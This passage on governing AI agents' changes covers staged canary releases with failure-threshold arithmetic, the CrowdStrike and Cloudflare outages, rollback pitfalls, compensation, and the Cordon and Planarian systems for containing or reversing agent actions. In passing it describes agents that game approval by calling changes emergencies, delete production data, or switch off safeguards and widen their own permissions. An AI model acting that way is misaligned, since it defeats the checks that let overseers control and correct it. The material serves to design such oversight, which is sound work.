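The same request form can be used for agent actions if software other than the agent fills in the fields that matter. An agent can write a convincing reason, risk assessment and back-out plan in seconds, so these are no longer a sign that somebody has thought about the change. Test results, row counts and the type of each target should come from a program that reads the live system or a recent copy of it.

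Separation of duties also remains useful, so the agent that proposes a change should not hold the credentials to approve it. A second model can review the change, as in PostgresAI's design, but two copies of one model may make the same mistake. A named employee should be responsible for the rules the models use to decide, because a company cannot hold a model to account.

Emergency changes need a fast route that still includes a check. At some of the firms the FCA studied, almost 20% of changes were classed as emergencies, compared with 3% to 5% overall. If normal approval takes a week, people have a reason to call their changes urgent, and an agent told to finish a task might learn to do the same. DORA advises making the normal process fast and reliable enough to handle emergencies too.

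Of the existing approval practices, the regular board meeting is the least suited to approving individual changes by agents. Board members could instead decide which procedures agents may run without asking, and study the incidents that follow. Software would have to handle the daily coordination, for example by stopping two agents from changing the same database at once.

Major changes caused 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents that the FCA counted, so even a perfect review of major changes would have prevented less than a fifth of them, although some of the other incidents were probably minor. On average, 1.6% of changes cause an incident. At that rate, a company that makes a hundred changes a day should expect one or two incidents daily, so it also has to limit the damage from changes it has already approved.

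## Staged release, rollback and undo

Engineers can limit the damage from a change without predicting its effect. They make the change on a small scale, measure the result, and then extend or reverse it. This works only if the first stage reveals the harm and the reversal restores what the change damaged. Many actions that agents propose fail one of these conditions.

### A release in stages

Suppose an agent has written a new version of an online shop's checkout, and a reviewer has approved its release.

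1. The release program installs the new version on enough servers to handle 1% of requests. The other servers keep the old version.
2. The program compares the two groups, mainly on failed requests and response times. If the new version is clearly worse, the program sends that 1% of requests back to the old version.
3. Otherwise it raises the share to 10% and waits longer, ideally through the busiest part of the day, because many performance faults appear only under heavy load.
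4. If the comparison still looks good, the program replaces the remaining servers in batches. AWS's *[DL.ADS.3] Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes replacing at most 33% of them at a time, so that the rest can carry the load.

Engineers call the first small group a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains why they measure it separately from the rest. If 5% of requests go to a version that fails 20% of the time, the error rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which can be mistaken for a routine problem. The two groups should also run at the same time, because comparing the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday would mix the effect of the release with the effect of the weekday.

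Comparing a canary with a control group can miss a problem if both groups share a database or another component. *Canary Analysis* (2018) describes a Google service that tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, not whether it is healthy. If the canary slows down a shared database, both groups get worse and the difference stays small. Google therefore also recommends absolute limits, such as a maximum error rate.

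There is little evidence on how many incidents staged release prevents. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, but Google Cloud reports this estimate while promoting a release tool that Google helped to develop.

### How many failures a 1% stage needs

Suppose 0.1% of the shop's checkout requests normally fail, and a fault in the new version raises this to 0.5%. The release program has to stop the release at some number of failures. If that number is too low, the program will stop harmless releases, and if it is too high, the program will miss faults.

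| Requests in the 1% stage | Expected failures without the fault | Expected failures with the fault | Stop at | Harmless releases stopped | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.4% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 0.4% | 4% |

The percentages come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Nine failures in 3,000 requests are enough to tell the fault from chance fairly reliably.

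If the shop receives 1,000 requests a second, the 1% stage collects 3,000 requests in five minutes. The fault causes about 12 extra failures in that time, compared with 1,200 if the shop had released the new version to everyone. A shop with 100,000 requests a day would need three days to collect 3,000 requests at 1%, so it should start with a larger share.

The calculation makes four assumptions, and each can fail.

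- Requests fail independently. If one customer's browser retries a broken request nine times, the program counts nine failures but has evidence of only one.
- The usual error rate is known exactly. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* advises teams to compare the canary with an equally small group of old-version servers started at the same moment, because newly started servers can behave differently. This comparison is fairer, but the small control group also varies by chance, which roughly doubles the number of requests needed.
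- Both groups receive the same kinds of request.
- The program checks one measurement once. If it checks twelve independent measurements, each with a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, it will stop about one harmless release in 20.

Smaller faults take far more data to detect. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.12% with similar reliability takes roughly half a million requests, or about 15 hours at ten requests a second. Google advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. A team whose agents propose a hundred changes a day therefore can't give each one a 15-hour test.

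The first stage also has to test the same thing as the later ones, which Atlassian's trial run on 30 sites did not.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers. It released new versions of the program in stages, first within CrowdStrike and then to early adopters, but it did not stage the release of the configuration files that describe new kinds of attack.

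At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a configuration file that crashed Windows. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had affected about 8.5 million devices by then.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers.

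1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule. Its definition had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
2. The first rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. Four releases between March and April caused no trouble.
3. One of the July rules required a specific value in the 21st field. A validation tool passed it, because the tool also assumed that the program would supply 21 values.
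4. The program tried to read a 21st value, reached past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had relied on the earlier tests, the validation tool and the successful releases in spring. Neither the tests nor those releases had required a specific value in the 21st field, so they could not reveal the mismatch.

The root-cause analysis lists the lack of a staged release as one of six findings. Even a tiny first stage would have exposed this fault, because a crash is much easier to detect than a small rise in errors. The first stage should also be small in absolute terms, because 1% of the affected devices would still be 85,000 crashed computers, compared with 850 at 0.01%.

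Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file protected only computers that came online afterwards. To repair a computer that had already crashed, somebody had to start it in safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. About 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were connected to CrowdStrike again by 29 July, ten days after the outage. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and waits between stages.

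Cloudflare also released software gradually but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. Its *Code Orange* (2025) reports that one such change caused an outage in November 2025 and another, on 5 December, interrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. The December change was urgent because it was part of an effort to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. Customers stay exposed until such a change reaches them, so urgent changes need stages of minutes instead of days.

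Cloudflare's follow-up post, *Code Orange*, reports that by spring 2026 the company had built a system that releases configuration in stages, monitors the result and can reverse a change automatically. Its traffic software should also keep using the last working configuration if it cannot read a new one. Many agent actions are small edits to settings, so a team that stages an agent's code but not its configuration changes leaves the same gap that Cloudflare's system was built to close.

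### Why rollback often fails

Rolling a program back to its previous version does not convert the data that the new version wrote, and it cannot change what other systems and people have already received.

Incompatible data is a common obstacle to rollback. In an example from AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, a new version compresses the data it stores, and the old version cannot read that data after a rollback.

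*Escaping Version Skew* (Ostrow, 2026), a talk by an OpenAI engineer, describes a case in which a cache shared by old and new servers made the comparison between versions misleading. The new servers stored entries that the old ones could not read, so all the errors appeared on the old version, and a canary comparison would have favoured the faulty new one. Rolling back made things worse because it brought back more old servers while the unreadable entries were still in the cache.

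AWS avoids the problem by splitting such a change into two releases. Suppose a team wants to switch a service's stored data from format A to format B.

1. In the first release, every server learns to read both formats but keeps writing A.
2. After a waiting period of usually a few days, the second release makes the servers write B.

Engineers can safely undo the second release because the version before it already reads both formats. They cannot then undo the first release as well, because the original version cannot read format B. AWS checks that every server has received the first release before it starts the second.

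A partial release can cause a failure that neither version has alone. In another of AWS's examples, two servers signal to each other every five seconds, and each closes the connection if it receives no signal in that time. An agent might propose changing the interval from 5 to 10 seconds, and the approval request would show one edited number. When some servers switch to the new interval, those still using the old one time out and close their connections to the updated servers.

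Some effects are beyond any rollback of software:

- If a migration has deleted the phone number column, the old program returns but the numbers do not.
- If the new version has emailed customers a wrong price, they keep the email.
- If an agent has pushed a password to a public repository, deleting the commit does not delete other people's copies.

Rollback can also come too late when a fault appears only at full scale. Suppose the old checkout keeps the shop's database 60% busy, and the new version needs twice as much database work per request. The database is 60.6% busy at the 1% stage and 66% busy at the 10% stage, so customers notice nothing. At 100%, the database would need 120% of its capacity, and the site fails. After the rollback, a backlog of retries may keep it overloaded for a while, as happened to Cloudflare's dashboard. The release program could have detected the fault at the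 first stage by measuring database work per request as well as errors.

### Undo and compensation

Engineers distinguish a true undo from a compensating action. With *s* as the state before the action, the difference is

```
undo:          F(undo, F(action, s)) = s
compensation:  F(compensation, F(action, s)) = an acceptable state
```

Moving a file back to its old folder is a true undo, while a refund is a compensating action, because the customer gets her money back but her bank statement still shows both the charge and the refund. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, gives the example of a company that sends a letter by mistake and then phones the customer to ask her to ignore it. The business has to decide whether such a remedy is good enough, and the people affected may disagree.

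The idea comes from databases. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long task into short transactions. If one fails, the database runs compensating transactions to amend those that already succeeded. Agents' tasks also often consist of many small steps over minutes or hours.

Some steps have no compensating action that would undo them. Microsoft calls the point of no return in such a task the pivot. For example, a shop processing an order can release reserved stock and refund a card payment, but once the courier has collected a personalised gift, it makes more sense to finish the order. Developers should therefore place the pivot as late as possible, and an approval just before it is more useful than one at the start of the task.

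Other people's actions complicate both kinds of reversal. Suppose an agent lowers a price from 20 to 15 euros, thirty customers buy the product, and a colleague then sets the price to 18. Restoring 20 would overwrite the colleague's decision and would not change what the thirty customers paid. A version check before the reversing write would at least detect the colleague's edit. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction* also notes that undoing steps in exact reverse order is not always best. If one data store is more sensitive to inconsistencies than another, the program should repair the more sensitive one first.

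### Cordon: holding effects until the end of the task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to avoid having to reverse an agent's effects by delaying them until it can judge the whole task. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message may reveal the key.

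1. Cordon intercepts every tool call before it runs.
2. It applies changes to files in a private copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else can.
3. It puts messages, network requests and other outside actions in an outbox without sending them.
4. It records which results led to which later steps. The message remains linked to the secret key even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact text.
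5. At the end it checks the private changes, the outbox and these links together. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised recipient, and another requires that every approval apply to one action, one recipient and a limited time.
6. If everything passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real workspace and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks with a built-in hazard, such as a helper command that secretly edits a security setting. An agent without protection carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built both the tasks and the rules, and the rules also defined what counted as a violation. The result is good evidence that Cordon enforces its rules across several steps, but weak evidence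 that it stops hazards no rule describes.

One of the hazards was a clean-up command that stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted too many files. Cordon counted the deletions in the private copy and discarded them because they exceeded a limit. A limit like this might have stopped the script that followed Windows junctions, though the prototype runs only on macOS and Linux.

Cordon increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, or 23%, when a simulated approver accepted everything. When the approver rejected risky tasks, the average was 23.6 seconds because those tasks ended early. The approver that accepted everything gave 45 approvals for 45 tasks, so a person would answer about one request per task instead of one per command.

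Cordon discarded the private changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. With `git reset` and a clean-up command instead, it could do so in 12, because Git does not restore some file permissions. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Cordon cannot contain a tool whose effects it cannot observe, so it either blocks the tool or records that an effect has escaped. It also cannot take back anything it has released from the outbox. Holding a request does not show what it will do. In the PocketOS case, the outbox would have contained a request to delete a volume identified only by a number, and somebody would still have had to look up what the volume held. Finally, some requests cannot wait in the outbox. An agent that books a flight and then a hotel near the airport needs the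 airline's answer before it can book the hotel.

### Planarian: restoring files, programs and remote data

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead lets the agent's actions take effect at once but records enough to reverse them. The system saves versions of the agent's surroundings, called statepoints, each covering local files, running programs and changes to remote data.

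Files and programs are the easier part. Between tool calls, Planarian briefly freezes the agent's sandbox, takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files, and saves the parts of the programs' memory that have changed since the last statepoint.

A remote database belongs to somebody else, so Planarian cannot freeze it. Instead, a proxy (a program that sits between the agent and the database) rewrites each request. For the deletion of unverified customers in the earlier example, it would work roughly like this:

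1. Save a copy of the 4,000 rows that the statement is about to delete.
2. Run the deletion.
3. Record which rows the statement affected.
4. Add the opposite action, inserting the saved rows again, to an undo log.

The first three steps form one transaction, so the database never deletes the rows without saving them. To return to a statepoint, Planarian runs the logged actions in reverse order, restores the files, and then restarts the programs from their saved memory. It keeps the agent's record of the conversation. The agent learns that the system has been rolled back and what went wrong, so it can avoid repeating the mistake.

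Saving statepoints takes little time because Planarian does most of the work while the agent waits for its language model. It added 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks, less than 3% for 16 software configuration tasks and 3% for 50 database tasks. Full snapshots added 20% for the system administration tasks and 59% for the software configuration tasks. Guo and colleagues obtained these figures by replaying recorded tool calls, so the figures measure speed, not how often users would notice a mistake in time to reverse it.

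The main weakness is the assumption that nobody else changes or relies on the data the agent uses. This is often true of a practice database but rarely of a production one. If a colleague edits a customer's address after the agent has, restoring the agent's saved row could overwrite the colleague's edit. If the shop ships an order to a wrong address before the rollback, the rollback cannot recall the parcel. The prototype also reverses remote changes only for SQL databases, and only if the agent uses the proxy. The undo log would not record changes made by a script that connects to the database directly.

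| Effect | Cordon | Planarian |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted local file | Stays in a private copy until the final check | Restores it from a snapshot |
| Running program | Does not restore it | Restores it with its memory |
| Changed rows in a remote database | Holds the request in the outbox | Makes the change at once and can reverse it |
| Email to a customer | Holds it, but cannot recall it once sent | Refuses it, because no later action can reverse it |
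| Secret that the agent has read | Blocks unauthorised messages derived from it | Leaves it in the agent's memory after a rollback |

Cordon is safer where other people would act on a wrong change immediately, while Planarian is more useful where the agent has to try something and learn from the result.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Both systems help mainly with mistakes that somebody notices soon. A deletion may go unnoticed until a monthly report fails, so deletions need longer protection.

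With delayed deletion, the system first marks data as deleted and removes it permanently only after a waiting period. In the customer example, the agent would run this statement:

```
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now() WHERE verified = false;
```

The shop's programs ignore marked rows, and a separate program removes them after 30 days. If the agent marks 4,000 customers instead of 40, an engineer can use the timestamp to find and clear those marks, which restores all 4,000. The agent's credentials must not let it skip the waiting period, as Atlassian's script did, because the delay would then offer no protection.

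Similarly, the agent can rename the phone number column from `phone` to `phone_old` instead of deleting it. The forgotten script that exports the numbers every night then fails, the customer reminders stop, and somebody investigates. Renaming the column back restores every number. The team loses one night's reminders but learns that the script depends on the column.

The waiting period has to be longer than the time people need to notice a loss. Railway's new 48-hour delay would be long enough for a customer's live booking system, but not for a table that an accountant opens once a quarter. Longer delays use more storage and can conflict with customers' right to have their data erased. Programs also need adjusting to handle data that is marked as deleted but still stored. For example, if the database allows only one account per email address, a customer whose account is marked as deleted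 can't register again with the same address until the account is permanently removed.

Backups cover losses that the delay does not, but only if the agent cannot reach them with the credentials it uses for the original data. At PocketOS, the agent reached both with the same credentials. It is safer to keep copies in a separate account that accepts new backups from production but not instructions to delete old ones. A mirror that copies every change is not enough, because it copies deletions too.

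Restoring a backup removes the good changes made since it was saved, along with the bad ones. If the shop saves a copy at 02:00 and an agent deletes the orders at 14:00, restoring the copy loses twelve hours of orders unless the shop keeps a log of later changes. Restoration can also be slow, as it was for Atlassian, so teams should practise restoring at the scale they might need.

### Actions that still need approval beforehand

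A team can let an agent make many changes without asking for approval, provided the team can test them on a small share of users, detect harm quickly and restore the earlier state. Five kinds of action usually don't meet all three conditions.

- **Disclosing private information.** This includes publishing code and sending customer data to an outside company. One recipient can be enough to cause the whole harm. The company can replace a leaked password, but not a leaked medical record.
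- **Commitments to outsiders.** An agent may sign a contract, pay a supplier or send a legal notice. For small payments a refund may be an adequate remedy, so a team can set an amount below which the agent need not ask.
- **Permanent deletion.** Examples are emptying a store of marked rows early, deleting the last backup and destroying the key to encrypted data.
- **Weakening the safeguards.** An agent might switch off deletion protection, shorten the life of backups, relax a release program's error limits or widen its own permissions. Health checks would show nothing wrong until a later mistake did more damage than it should have.
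- **Changes that reach everyone at once.** Restructuring the only copy of a busy table is an example. Engineers can rehearse it on a clone, but they can't apply it to 1% of the customers first.

Staging can still reduce the damage when an action can't be undone but can be split into parts. If a shop's agent wants to send 12,000 payment reminders, a person can approve the first 20, compare them with the bank records and wait for replies before approving the rest. If mistakes turn up, the shop can stop the other 11,980 reminders, though it can't take back the first 20.
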